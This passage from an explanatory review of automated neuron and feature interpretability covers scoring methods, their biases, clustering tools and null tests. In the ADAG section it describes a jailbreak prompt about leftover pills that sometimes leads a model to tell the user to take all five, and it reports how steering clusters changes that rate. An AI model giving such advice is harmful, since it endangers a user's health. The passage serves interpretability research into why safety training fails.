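The researchers then used the winning explanations to train better explainers, a step known as distillation. They drew 50 candidates from GPT-4o-mini for each of 2,000 neurons and trained the same model to write the winning explanation directly. This trained version wrote the candidates for the published catalogue. The researchers then used explanations from the catalogue to train an explainer based on Llama-3.1-8B, which anyone with suitable hardware can run. It scored slightly higher than the trained GPT-4o-mini. Generating and scoring the catalogue cost $15,951 for GPT-4o-mini and $5,174 for computing time.

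#### The comparison with a human expert

On the last third of the corpus, the automated explanations of 100 neurons had an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for those written by a human expert. The expert was one of the researchers, chosen because they scored best of four people who tried the task. The expert could see the simulator's score and revise their text to raise it, and made about three attempts per neuron, while the explainer made 25.

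Because the simulator had been trained on automated explanations, Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had no such training. The average scores fell to 0.38 for the automated explanations and 0.34 for the other set, so the automated explanations' advantage did not depend entirely on the trained simulator. However, the test measures how well an explanation helps a language model predict activations, and a person reading both sets might not prefer the automated one.

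Changing only the simulator, with the same explanations and neurons, lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.38, a much larger difference than the gap between machine and human. The difference between 0.61 and the 0.151 reported by Bills and colleagues therefore doesn't show that explanations had become four times as good. Choi and colleagues point out that the two studies also examined different models and took their exemplars from different sources.

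### Four ways to score an explanation

Simulation predicts how strongly a unit will activate on each token. A typical SAE feature is active in fewer than one in 10,000 passages, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that an explanation should above all separate the passages where the feature is active from the rest, which is a simpler task than simulation. Their group, the research organisation EleutherAI, introduced two scores based on this principle, detection and fuzzing. Puri and colleagues later added purity, which works in the opposite direction by taking the explanation as given and testing whether the activations fit it.

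**Simulation** is the Pearson correlation between predicted activations p and true activations a over all tokens in the test passages:

simulation = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²)

Here p̄ and ā are the averages. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the predictions are no better than chance. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number doesn't change the score, so only the relative strengths of the predictions have to be right.

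**Detection** shows the scorer whole passages and asks which ones activate the unit. EleutherAI measured it by balanced accuracy:

detection = ½ × (share of activating passages accepted + share of non-activating passages rejected)

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect scorer gets 1. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the scorer rates a random activating passage higher than a random non-activating one, with ties counting half. If the scorer can only answer yes or no, the two measures are equal.

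**Fuzzing** uses the same formula, but some tokens in each passage are marked, and the question is whether the marks are in the right place. EleutherAI's first version used seven activating passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range. Five of each seven had marks on the tokens that activated the feature, and two had marks on other tokens chosen at random.

**Purity** begins with a language model that rates passages for how clearly they express the explanation's concept, from 0 to 2. Puri and colleagues drop the passages that got a 1, as ambiguous, and sort the rest by activation. They then lower a threshold through the list:

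purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

At threshold j, rⱼ is the share of concept passages above the threshold, and pⱼ is the share of passages above it that express the concept. Purity is 1 when every concept passage activates the unit more strongly than any passage that doesn't express the concept. It falls when the unit also activates strongly on text that the explanation doesn't cover.

### Too broad and too narrow

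EleutherAI uses a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" to illustrate the two basic ways an explanation can be wrong. The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. The six made-up sentences below show how each score treats these two explanations. Each word counts as one token, and the activation is 0 on every word except "stop" in the first two sentences.

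| Sentence | Activation on "stop" |
|---|---|
| Please don't stop now | 10 |
| They won't stop here | 10 |
| The bus stop moved | 0 |
| We stop for lunch | 0 |
| She likes green tea | – |
| Rain fell all night | – |

Suppose the simulator follows each explanation exactly. For the broad explanation, it predicts 10 on "stop" in four sentences and 0 on the other 20 tokens. The true activations average 20/24 and the predictions average 40/24. The numerator of the formula is 166.7 and the denominator is √(333.3 × 183.3) = 247.2, so the score is 0.67. For the narrow explanation, the simulator predicts 10 only in the first sentence, and the score is 91.7 / √(95.8 × 183.3) = 0.69.

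In the detection test, the broad explanation leads the scorer to accept both activating sentences but reject only two of the other four, so the score is ½ × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75. With the narrow explanation, the scorer accepts one of the two activating sentences and rejects all four others, which also gives 0.75. The broad explanation produces false positives and the narrow one produces a false negative, but neither the simulation score nor the detection score distinguishes them.

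For fuzzing, suppose the scorer receives the first two sentences twice, once with "stop" marked and once with the last word marked. The broad explanation lets the scorer sort all four versions correctly, because every "stop" in these sentences activates the feature. The narrow explanation leads it to reject the correct mark in "They won't stop here", and the score drops to 0.75.

The narrow explanation gets the lowest purity score, 0.5. Only the first sentence expresses its concept, but the second activates the feature just as strongly, so half of the strong activations are unexplained. The broad explanation fits four sentences. Two of them are the only sentences at the top of the list, and the other two are counted only when the threshold drops to 0, where all six sentences are included. Its purity is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4/6 = 0.83.

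| Explanation | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the word "stop" | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The broad explanation loses points only because two of the non-activating sentences happen to contain "stop". Researchers usually draw these passages at random, and few random passages contain any given word. If "He reads old books" and "My keys are lost" replace the sentences about the bus stop and the lunch, the broad explanation gets 1.00 on all four scores and looks as good as the accurate one. The narrow explanation's scores don't change. Random comparison passages therefore favour broad explanations, and EleutherAI acknowledges that both simulation and its own tests have this weakness.

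Puri and colleagues report a real case much like this. One feature responded to having something "under one's belt", and its published description was "belt". Purity was high, but the description failed on a fifth kind of score, clarity. To measure clarity, a language model writes new text from the description, and the researchers check whether that text activates the feature more than ordinary text does. Sentences about belts mostly did not activate it more.

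Neither EleutherAI score measures how well an explanation predicts the strength of an activation. If the activation after "won't" were 6 instead of 10, the accurate explanation would still get 1.00 for detection, but its simulation score would fall to 0.97 because the simulator would have no reason to predict a weaker activation there. Ignoring strength matters little for a feature that is almost always at zero, but it can matter more for neurons, whose activations vary continuously and are seldom exactly zero.

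#### Cost and agreement with people

Detection and fuzzing became popular partly because they are cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Detection would cost $588, fuzzing $676, and simulation about $3,600 if the model makes all its predictions in one pass, or $18,700 if it makes them one token at a time. The one-pass method needs access to the model's probabilities for tokens in the prompt, which the companies behind the strongest closed models did not provide.

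The same researchers asked people to rate 81 explanations on about 700 passages. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. By that standard, fuzzing is better than simulation and detection is about as good, though both take less compute. However, EleutherAI had reported that in its first version of fuzzing, the scorer agreed with detection on correctly marked passages but failed badly at spotting wrongly marked ones, even though random tokens should be easy to reject. This matters because a scorer that accepts nearly every mark can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

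Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score, since each misses something. In the "stop" example, a high fuzzing score with a lower detection score would suggest that the explanation names the right word but omits the necessary context. Scores with the same name may not be comparable. Van der Ben and colleagues test detection with each feature's ten most strongly activating passages, while EleutherAI draws equally from each tenth of the activation range, which makes the test harder. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that the scores depend heavily on which passages the software happens to draw.

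### What choosing the best candidate does to its score

Each candidate explanation's score is estimated from a limited set of passages, so some candidates score too high by chance. Keeping the highest scorer out of k tends to select one of these. For example, 25 equally good explanations might all score 0.50 on an unlimited supply of text. If the errors in their measured scores are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest of the 25 will score about 0.70 on average. On new passages, that same explanation will average 0.50.

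The real effect is smaller, because candidates differ in quality and share the same test passages, so some of the luck affects them all equally. Choi and colleagues measured it for 100 neurons by scoring the winners again on passages not used in the selection. The scores fell by 0.04 on average and kept nearly the same order. Because of this rescoring, the 0.61 in the human comparison is free of this bias, but the scores that Choi and colleagues report for the model as a whole are not, since they come from the passages used for selection. Rescoring every winner would have taken 116 hours on a graphics processor, about a twenty-fifth of the time the selection took.

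The score also depends on the number of attempts. Choi and colleagues found that the average score of the best of k explanations rises with k along a power law, quickly at first and then more slowly. Their untrained explainer needed about 150 candidates to match the trained one's result with 50. A neuron that scores 0.6 after one attempt is probably easier to explain than one that reached 0.6 only after 50. A low score is stronger evidence that a neuron is hard to explain when it is the best of many, since a single bad explanation may just mean that the explainer missed the pattern.

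Picking the highest-scoring of 25 explanations also favours whatever kind the scorer tends to reward, accurate or not, and testing on fresh passages does not correct this. With random comparison passages, for example, "the word 'stop'" and "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" get the same score, so the software cannot tell which is accurate. Testing the winner on a second random sample would give another tie. Distillation passes the scorer's bias on, because the next explainer learns to write what the scorer rewarded. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator may learn links between wording and activations that mean nothing to a person. A simulator may also predict part of the activation pattern from the passage alone.

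Puri and colleagues checked whether selecting for high simulation scores had done harm in the Transluce catalogue. They took 1,000 neurons from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the tenth with the best simulation scores with the whole sample. The top tenth had only slightly better clarity and worse purity, so the selection had favoured neurons that also activated strongly on text outside their explanations. Puri and colleagues' own descriptions of the same neurons had slightly lower clarity but much higher purity. They suspect that the Transluce explainer learned to neglect qualities the simulation test does not measure, because it was trained on the explanations that scored best on that test.

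One remedy is to select by one score and report another. A second is to replace random comparison passages with near misses, such as other uses of "stop". EleutherAI tried to find near misses automatically by taking passages that activate features with similar directions. But two similar features are often active on the same passage, so a supposed near miss may also activate the feature being explained. The group had not solved this problem.

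### Activations of ordinary strength

The explainer usually receives only the passages that activate a unit most strongly. Suppose a neuron reaches 12 on recipes and 8 on tax law, and a large corpus contains 500 recipes on which it exceeds 8. The 20 strongest passages will all be recipes, as will the 20 strongest in the held-out text. Five random passages are unlikely to include any tax law. "Recipes" will therefore get an excellent simulation score, but someone who sees the neuron activate at 7 on a question about tax deductions will read an explanation unrelated to the question.

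Paulo and colleagues measured how much this matters for SAE features. They wrote explanations of more than 500 features from different samples of exemplars, then tested each explanation on 100 non-activating passages and ten activating passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range. Explanations based on the strongest exemplars were concise, specific and the best at rejecting non-activating passages. They were also the worst at recognising activating passages, and got worse as the activations became weaker. Explanations based on the whole range lost less accuracy on weak activations but were sometimes so broad that they conveyed little. Testing only on strong activations, as many earlier studies did, would have made the narrow explanations look better and hidden their failures on weaker activations.

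Some of the loss at weak activations may not come from flaws in the explanation. EleutherAI found that a feature's weakest activations tend to be less related to what the feature represents, particularly in small SAEs. This fits Tigges and colleagues' finding that neurons matter mostly in roughly the top or bottom 3% of their range. But 3% of a ten-million-token sample is 300,000 tokens, and the explainer reads 10 to 20 passages. Even if activations in the middle of the range can safely be ignored, the exemplars cover only a small fraction of the activations that matter.

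Sampling more widely makes explanations harder to write, because each one has to cover more varied text. Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer 40 passages per feature and found that showing it more raised scores only slightly. They kept each passage to 32 tokens, which they expect to be too short for features that respond to patterns across longer stretches of text.

### Explainers that revise and experiment

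The procedures described so far generate explanations and then use the real activations to choose the best one. Two systems from 2026 use the activations to improve the explanations. One of them also gives a neuron several explanations, instead of describing all its different uses in a single phrase.

#### NeuronScope

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) start with a broad description of a neuron's exemplars and have GPT-4o split it into conditions that could each be true or false on their own. A second model turns each condition into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings. The system keeps the most central condition from each group and treats it as one of the neuron's meanings.

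GPT-4o then refines each meaning in up to five rounds. In each round it receives the earlier versions and their simulation scores, writes eight new ones and keeps the best. Liu and colleagues tested the method on four layers each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, with 200 neurons per layer. Refinement raised the average score by about 0.05 in Llama and by 0.06 to 0.10 in the other two. Llama neurons averaged about five meanings each, and neurons in the other models averaged a little over two.

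Scores rose on the chosen measure, but the experiment compared one unrefined explanation with the best of up to 40 later attempts. Drawing 40 independent explanations and keeping the best would also have raised the score, so the experiment doesn't show how much the revision contributed. Liu and colleagues also chose the neurons that activated most often, and these may have more meanings than most neurons.

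The number of meanings is harder to interpret because the system groups sentences in the explanation rather than the passages that activate the neuron. If GPT-4o describes one pattern in three ways, the system may count three meanings. For one Llama neuron that responds to American university towns, the three results were the town name "Rolla", the names of towns with notable institutions, and the names of towns anywhere in the world, each broader than the last. Grouping can also lose a condition. The first descriptions of neuron 8,893 in layer 5 included words such as "calculate" and "compute", but all six final explanations concern symbols, comments and faults in program code.

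#### SAEExplainer

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, train an explainer that reads no exemplars. It receives the feature's direction, v, as an addition to its own internal state. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and after the second layer the researchers change the residual stream h at that token:

new h = h + (length of h / length of v) × v

The scaling gives the added vector the same norm as the one already there, so that it affects the explainer's output without overriding the rest of the prompt. The explainer is a chat version of the model under study because the direction has to fit the explainer's residual stream.

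At first the explainer cannot put such a vector into words, so He and colleagues begin by training it to reproduce existing explanations from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. They then have it write several explanations for each of a new set of features and test every one. Another language model writes texts that match the explanation, and the researchers run the model under study on them and record the feature's highest activation. For each feature, they pair the explanation that produced the highest activation with one that did clearly worse but still sounds plausible. They train the explainer on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes it more likely to write explanations like the better one in each pair. The improved explainer then writes new candidates for a second round of the same training.

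For example, one feature's explanation after the initial training was about naval ships and their specifications, and none of the texts written from it activated the feature. After the first round, the explanation was about shipbuilding and the fates of classes of ship, and 80% of the texts activated the feature. After the second, it was about the building, commissioning and cancellation of Royal Navy ships, and all of the texts did.

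Across six layers of three models, texts written from SAEExplainer's explanations activated the intended feature more often than texts written from Neuronpedia's, including those Neuronpedia obtained from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 58.4% of the texts written from SAEExplainer's explanations activated the feature, compared with 33.9% for Neuronpedia's default explanations and 55.7% for Claude's. Training on real activations thus let a small open model slightly outperform much larger ones.

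The reward favors explanations that are too narrow, whereas simulation with random comparison passages favors ones that are too broad. The explanation "the word 'stop'" would score badly because many sentences with "stop" leave the feature at zero. "'Stop' after 'don't'" would earn the full reward, because one strong response is enough and the reward doesn't test for other triggers such as "won't". The success rate in the comparison also misses other triggers, since it too depends on text written from the explanation.

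Two of the published examples show that the passages in a corpus that activate a feature most strongly are not always close to the strongest it can respond to, so an explainer given only those passages may miss what triggers the feature. One feature responds to material about the programming language Dart. A sentence written from SAEExplainer's explanation activated it at 135.5, while the highest activation in Neuronpedia's records was 80.6. The other feature had a recorded maximum of 3.0 but reached 12.4 on a sentence listing three invented films with "Hates" in their titles. Its explanation is "titles of films that include the word 'Hates'", with some further detail about provocative or humorous themes. Testing the feature on a sentence about somebody who hates Mondays would show whether the word needs to be in a film title.

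## How ranked units are grouped into clusters

A list of fifty active neurons is slow to read and usually repetitive, since many neurons have nearly the same explanation. Researchers therefore group the neurons and name each group. At first they did this by hand, which *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) estimates takes an experienced analyst about two hours for a single prompt. Arora and colleagues manually grouped their 23 hand-picked neurons from the Dallas question, but they considered the full list of 257 too long for a person to interpret easily and called for a principled way to cluster it.

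Groups are also convenient to experiment on. Arora and colleagues steered each of their six groups in turn, and steering five of them changed the model's top answer in the way the groups' names suggested. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering the "state" group left the top answer unchanged, although its name fits the question as well as the other names do.

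### Monitor's procedure

Transluce's Monitor automates the grouping. It starts with the neurons at the top of its response ranking and works from their explanations:

1. It filters out uninteresting explanations.
2. It shortens the remaining ones.
3. It embeds each one, which means turning it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. It clusters the lists by average linkage on their cosine similarity, with a threshold of 0.6.
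5. A language model names each cluster and rates how alike its members are, from 1 (most similar) to 7.
6. The interface shows only clusters that have at least three neurons and a rating of 3 or better.

Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two that have nothing in common. Average linkage starts with each explanation in its own cluster. It repeatedly merges the two clusters with the highest average similarity between their members, and stops when no pair of clusters has an average that reaches the threshold.

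Suppose three neurons have the explanations "Bible verses", "chapter numbers in scripture" and "numbered sections of laws". The first two have a similarity of 0.85, the second and third 0.65, and the first and third 0.45. The first two merge. The third has an average similarity of 0.55 to that pair, which is below the threshold, so it stays out even though its similarity to the second neuron is above the threshold. The pair is too small to be shown, so the user sees no cluster. With a threshold of 0.5, all three neurons would have formed a visible cluster.

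The first step removes neurons based on their explanations, however high they rank. On an arithmetic problem, for example, it could easily drop the neuron for sums ending in 1, because that neuron's published explanation is about the word "and".

### The experiment with 9.8 and 9.11

In Transluce's main demonstration, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often made the well-known mistake of choosing 9.11 when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger. Monitor showed a cluster about Bible verses among the neurons active on this question, which suggested that the model made the mistake because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 in the Bible.

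The researchers tested the idea on 1,280 questions that compared numbers of this kind. The unmodified model got 55% right, little better than guessing. Accuracy was between 54% and 57% with 500 random neurons set to zero, and 76% with 500 "bible verses" neurons set to zero. Transluce reports 77% for a combined set of neurons in one part of its write-up and 79% in another.

The discrepancy doesn't affect the main result, but it affects whether we can conclude that the combined set was better than the Bible neurons alone. With 1,280 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 76% is about 1.2 percentage points. A rise from 76% to 77% could easily be chance, while a rise to 79% would be some evidence that the added neurons contributed.

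A cluster about climbing had no significant effect, although its connection to the mistake was just as plausible, since a 5.11 route is harder than a 5.9 in the American grading system. A plausible connection between a cluster's name and a mistake is therefore poor evidence that the cluster causes the mistake. The researchers also found and tested the clusters on the same examples, so the neurons may fit those examples better than new ones.

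They also caution that the gain might come from quieting many active concepts at once, whatever those concepts are. The test with random neurons doesn't rule this out, because most neurons picked at random are barely active on a given question, so removing them quiets very little. The climbing result counts against it somewhat, but a better control would be to remove several sets of 500 neurons that are as active as the Bible neurons and have unrelated explanations.

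Even if the neurons cause the mistake, their name may be wrong, since some neurons labelled biblical are also active on other text. Perhaps these neurons respond to any pair of numbers separated by a punctuation mark, and Bible references just activate them most strongly. Setting them to zero would then improve the answers just as much, but the model's mistake would have nothing to do with scripture.

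A user's comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' letter announcing the lab, describes a similar case. After Llama answered that "berry" contains no r's, the user found clusters about currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed them, the model gave the right answer, two. This example shows how people use the clusters, but it is weak evidence that the currency neurons caused the error because it covers only one question and has no control.

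### How errors in explanations reach the clusters

Monitor clusters similar explanations, so any errors in the explanations carry over to the clusters. An explainer may make the same mistake about several neurons. If it described five "ab" neurons like neuron 8,883 as responding to mentions of stability, they would form a tight cluster about stability with an excellent rating. Repeating a mistake improves the rating because the rating compares the explanations with one another and not with the neurons.

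Grouping by explanation also separates neurons that work together but have different explanations. The explanation of the "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe doesn't mention John, so nothing in it would lead Monitor to group the neuron with others that promote the name. Conversely, two neurons that respond to the same text can push the answer in opposite directions. Their explanations will match, so they can end up in the same cluster, and steering that cluster may do nothing because their effects cancel out.

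The best recent evidence for grouping by explanation comes from *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, in which a language model reads the explanations and forms the groups without using embeddings. On questions about state capitals, the pipeline recovered a group for the unstated intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 prompts. Its groups also scored as interpretable as those made by people on automated measures. The state-capital questions are a favourable test, because the intermediate step is a named place and earlier work had already found neurons with fitting explanations. The researchers also annotated 200 Wikipedia prompts and had a model flag the ones worth a person's attention. This modest use can tolerate some wrong group names.

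### Grouping units by what they do

Units can instead be grouped by their behaviour and explained afterwards. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) groups SAE features by whether they are active on the same samples of text. For every pair of features, the researchers calculated how much one feature's activity reveals about the other's. They connected the top 1% of pairs in a network and ran Leiden, an algorithm that looks for densely connected groups. Dropping groups with fewer than four features left 814 clusters. Bad explanations can't distort these clusters, but features that are active together may not contribute to the same output.

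Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, instead compare neurons by their causes and effects. For each neuron on each prompt, they estimate how much every input token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to the logits of the likely next tokens. Two neurons then have an input similarity a and an output similarity b, both cosine similarities with negative values replaced by zero. These combine as

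similarity = 2ab / (a + b),

averaged over the prompts on which both neurons appear. If two neurons respond to the same words but have opposite effects, a might be 0.9 and b zero, so their similarity is zero. A plain average would have given 0.45. In tests on the capitals questions with 64 clusters, this rule put almost no neurons with entirely opposite effects together. Standard k-means clustering on the same data did so for 10.3% of the pairs within its clusters.

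The clusters were still not clearly separated, scoring 0.19 on a measure that runs from −1 to 1. The researchers also chose the number of clusters, 64, themselves. Even so, ablating some clusters clearly changed the model's answers. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Ablating a cluster named "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, while ablating one named "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer.

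A second test used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training should prevent. The user complains of "ridiculous" advice and says they have five pills left over and are in a hurry, and the model sometimes tells them to take all five. Arora and colleagues formed 20 clusters from many variants of the prompt. On the original prompt, they then zeroed or doubled each cluster's activations and sampled 50 answers each time. Without either change, 28% of the answers were harmful. The correlation in the table is between a cluster's attribution and the rate of harmful answers across the variants.

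| Cluster name | Correlation with harm | Harmful when set to zero | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

Only the first two of the five clusters behaved as both their names and their correlations suggested, and removing the first also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. "Medication safety deflection" had higher attribution on variants that produced fewer harmful answers, so removing it should have increased harmful answers, but they disappeared. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the number of harmful answers. Arora and colleagues think that "urgent medication reminders" is responsible for following instructions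 in general, which its name does not suggest. Clustering by cause and effect thus found groups that strongly influence the answer, but an investigator who relied on the names would have steered some of them in the wrong direction.

#### Communities that recur across prompts

A clustering algorithm returns groups even if their members don't work together. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) makes this point about attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to read from. At one stage of training, some heads had a sharp, recognisable attention pattern, but removing them did not cause the damage expected if they shared a function.

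Shilov and colleagues started with lists of high-attribution neurons for ten million prompts and connected pairs of neurons that appeared on the same lists more often than chance would predict. Two neurons that each appear for 1% of the prompts would appear together for about 1,000 prompts by chance (1% of 1% of ten million). To be connected, a pair had to appear together at least eight standard deviations more often than expected, or for about 1,250 prompts in this example. The Leiden algorithm then divided the resulting network of neurons into groups, called communities, of up to 128 neurons.

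Each community was tested on new prompts, in some or all of the layers it spans, and had to meet three requirements. First, removing its neurons had to change the model's next-token probabilities substantially. Second, removing the other neurons in the same layers, except for a few that are always active, had to leave the probabilities nearly unchanged. Third, removing the community and the rest of those layers together had to change the prediction. Without this third requirement, a community could pass the second test in layers that didn't matter to the answer.

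One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Removing these neurons changed the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". Keeping only these six neurons and four always-active ones, out of the 86,016 in those six layers, largely preserved the prediction on most prompts ending in "an".

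Removing any one of the six did almost nothing, because the others compensated. Someone who tested them individually would have concluded that none mattered. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron ruined the prediction.

The communities explain only a small part of the model's behaviour. For 10.3% of new prompts, at least one community passed all the tests in at least one layer. In a smaller comparison the figure was 9.9%, and it fell to 2.9% when the researchers shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. Because shuffled groups sometimes pass, passing on a single prompt is weak evidence that a group belongs together, much weaker than passing on thousands of prompts that all end in "an". When the researchers built the communities from lists ranked by activation alone, the figure was between 2.5% and 2.7%,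 no better than with shuffled groups. Attribution was therefore far more useful than activation for finding neurons that work together.

Each run of Leiden puts a neuron in only one community, so a neuron with two uses may be missing from one of the groups it belongs to. Shilov and colleagues partly avoid this by running the algorithm at six levels of detail and pooling the results. They also measured attribution only at the last token of each prompt, which hides cooperation between neurons at different positions. They used GPT-5.6 Terra to label the communities by function and warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad. As in *ADAG*, a bad label misdescribes a group but doesn't change its members.

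### Modes of a single neuron

Tigges and colleagues group the separate occasions on which a single neuron is active, whereas every method so far groups whole neurons or, at most, single polarities of them. For each occasion, they trace which earlier neurons drove the activation and which later neurons used the output. Occasions with similar circuits form a mode. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with a much larger causal effect than the others. For instance, one neuron is usually related to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

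If the published explanation for that neuron mentioned only Colorado, Monitor would wrongly put it in a cluster about American states even on a prompt about a tornado. A tool with a record of the neuron's modes could check which one was active on the prompt before assigning the neuron to a cluster.

Modes also differ from the meanings that Liu and colleagues obtain by splitting a neuron's explanation. A neuron can have the same function on two unrelated kinds of text, as the "John" neuron does. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* to which an automated tool attributed unrelated functions. The neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

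The number of modes a neuron has still depends on the investigator's choices. Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neuron polarities in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. He adds that the share changes with how many weak activations are counted and with what the investigator regards as one thing. The *Titanic* neuron's weaker activations, for example, extend to other voyages and steam engines. Modes also depend on the method used to trace the circuits. If it misses a route by which a neuron affects the output, two uses that differ only in that route will end up in the same mode.

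## Whether a high score is evidence about the explanation

A fuzzing score of 0.84 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the explanation may not account for the whole difference. The score also depends on how the software built the test passages, the kind of unit it tested and the formula. To find out what the explanation contributed, researchers can rerun the test without it, or remove something else that the score is supposed to depend on. Statisticians call such a comparison a null.

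*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous null. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis found places in the fish's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper recommends running interpretability methods on dead salmon deliberately. A researcher applies the whole method to B systems that lack the mechanism in question and computes

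p = (1 + number of null runs that score at least as high as the real run) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 null runs matches the real score, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If two of them do, p is 3/21, or about 0.14, and the real score is not unusual. The choice of null matters more than the arithmetic because each null tests a different claim. Removing the explanation shows whether the score depends on it, and removing the model's training shows whether the score depends on anything the model learned.

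### Scoring without the explanation

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) measured how well a simple rule can do on public test sets if it ignores both the explanation and the text. Most of the data came from Neuronpedia, which stores past fuzzing runs for an SAE on GPT-2 small. A typical run has 20 windows of 17 tokens in which the feature is active and five in which it is not. Every window has some marked tokens.

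The number of marks indicates whether a window is active, because the software sets it differently for the two kinds of window. In an active window, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the window's highest. An inactive window has no activations to mark, so the software marks n tokens chosen by a seeded random draw, where n is the average number of tokens with any activation in the active windows, rounded up. More tokens have some activation than reach the 30% threshold, so inactive windows usually get more marks.

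Suppose three tokens in an active window have activations of 10, 2 and 1. Only the first reaches the threshold of 3, so the window has one mark. If the active windows average 2.4 tokens with some activation, each inactive window gets three marks. A rule that accepts every window except those with exactly three marks will classify both kinds correctly, even if the explanation is blank. In a stored run for feature 24,047, every active window had one mark and every inactive window had two, and a similar rule got all 25 windows right.

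Across 1,001 runs for 500 random features, active windows had 1.9 marks on average and inactive ones 3.6. With n supplied, the counting rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. The rule fails only when an active window has exactly n marks, as 613 of about 10,000 did. It therefore classified 93.9% of active windows and all inactive windows correctly, which gives ½ × (0.939 + 1) = 0.969.

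Knowing n is an unfair advantage, so Chen also tried a rule that accepts any window with fewer marks than the most heavily marked window in its run. This rule came from looking at the data, so Chen tested it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs for Gemma-2-2B, the difference was too uncertain to tell which did better. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. The reconstruction looks sound, because Neuronpedia's scoring code produced identical marks and reproduced the stored order of the windows in all 2,030 runs.

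Other test sets have different cues. Neuronpedia centres its stored GPT-2 windows on the strongest activation, so 91.3% of the active ones peak on the ninth token. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives an average simulation score of 0.732. The current version of EleutherAI's software marks the same position in every inactive window, and a rule that checks only that position scores 0.978 on fuzzing.

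OpenAI's 2023 test sets mix a neuron's top passages with random ones. On 400 of those neurons, a predictor that gives every token its passage's true average activation scores 0.288, well above the 0.160 of GPT-4's simulations. Chen splits the simulation score into two parts to show how this can happen:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

Here r_b is the correlation between the passages' average activations and their average predictions, and r_w is the correlation within passages after subtracting those averages. η measures how much of the variation in the activations lies between passages, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it, and η̂ does the same for the predictions. If the predictions never vary within a passage, η̂ is 1, the first term is zero and the score cannot exceed η, which is 0.288 here. A simulator could therefore match GPT-4's score by identifying the right passages,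 without identifying which words in them activate the neuron. An explanation that names the topic of those passages would deserve some credit, but the combined score does not show that it got only the topic right.

#### What the language models did with the cues

The counting rule's success does not mean that the language models counted marks. Chen tested this by giving each inactive window the marks of an active one, which reduced the rule's score to 0.499. The score of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001. The evidence is less clear for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which accepted active windows 24 percentage points less often in the same run when the middle token was unmarked. For Llama, the difference was about 4 points and could be due to chance. Google has retired that Gemini model, so Chen could not rerun it without the cues.

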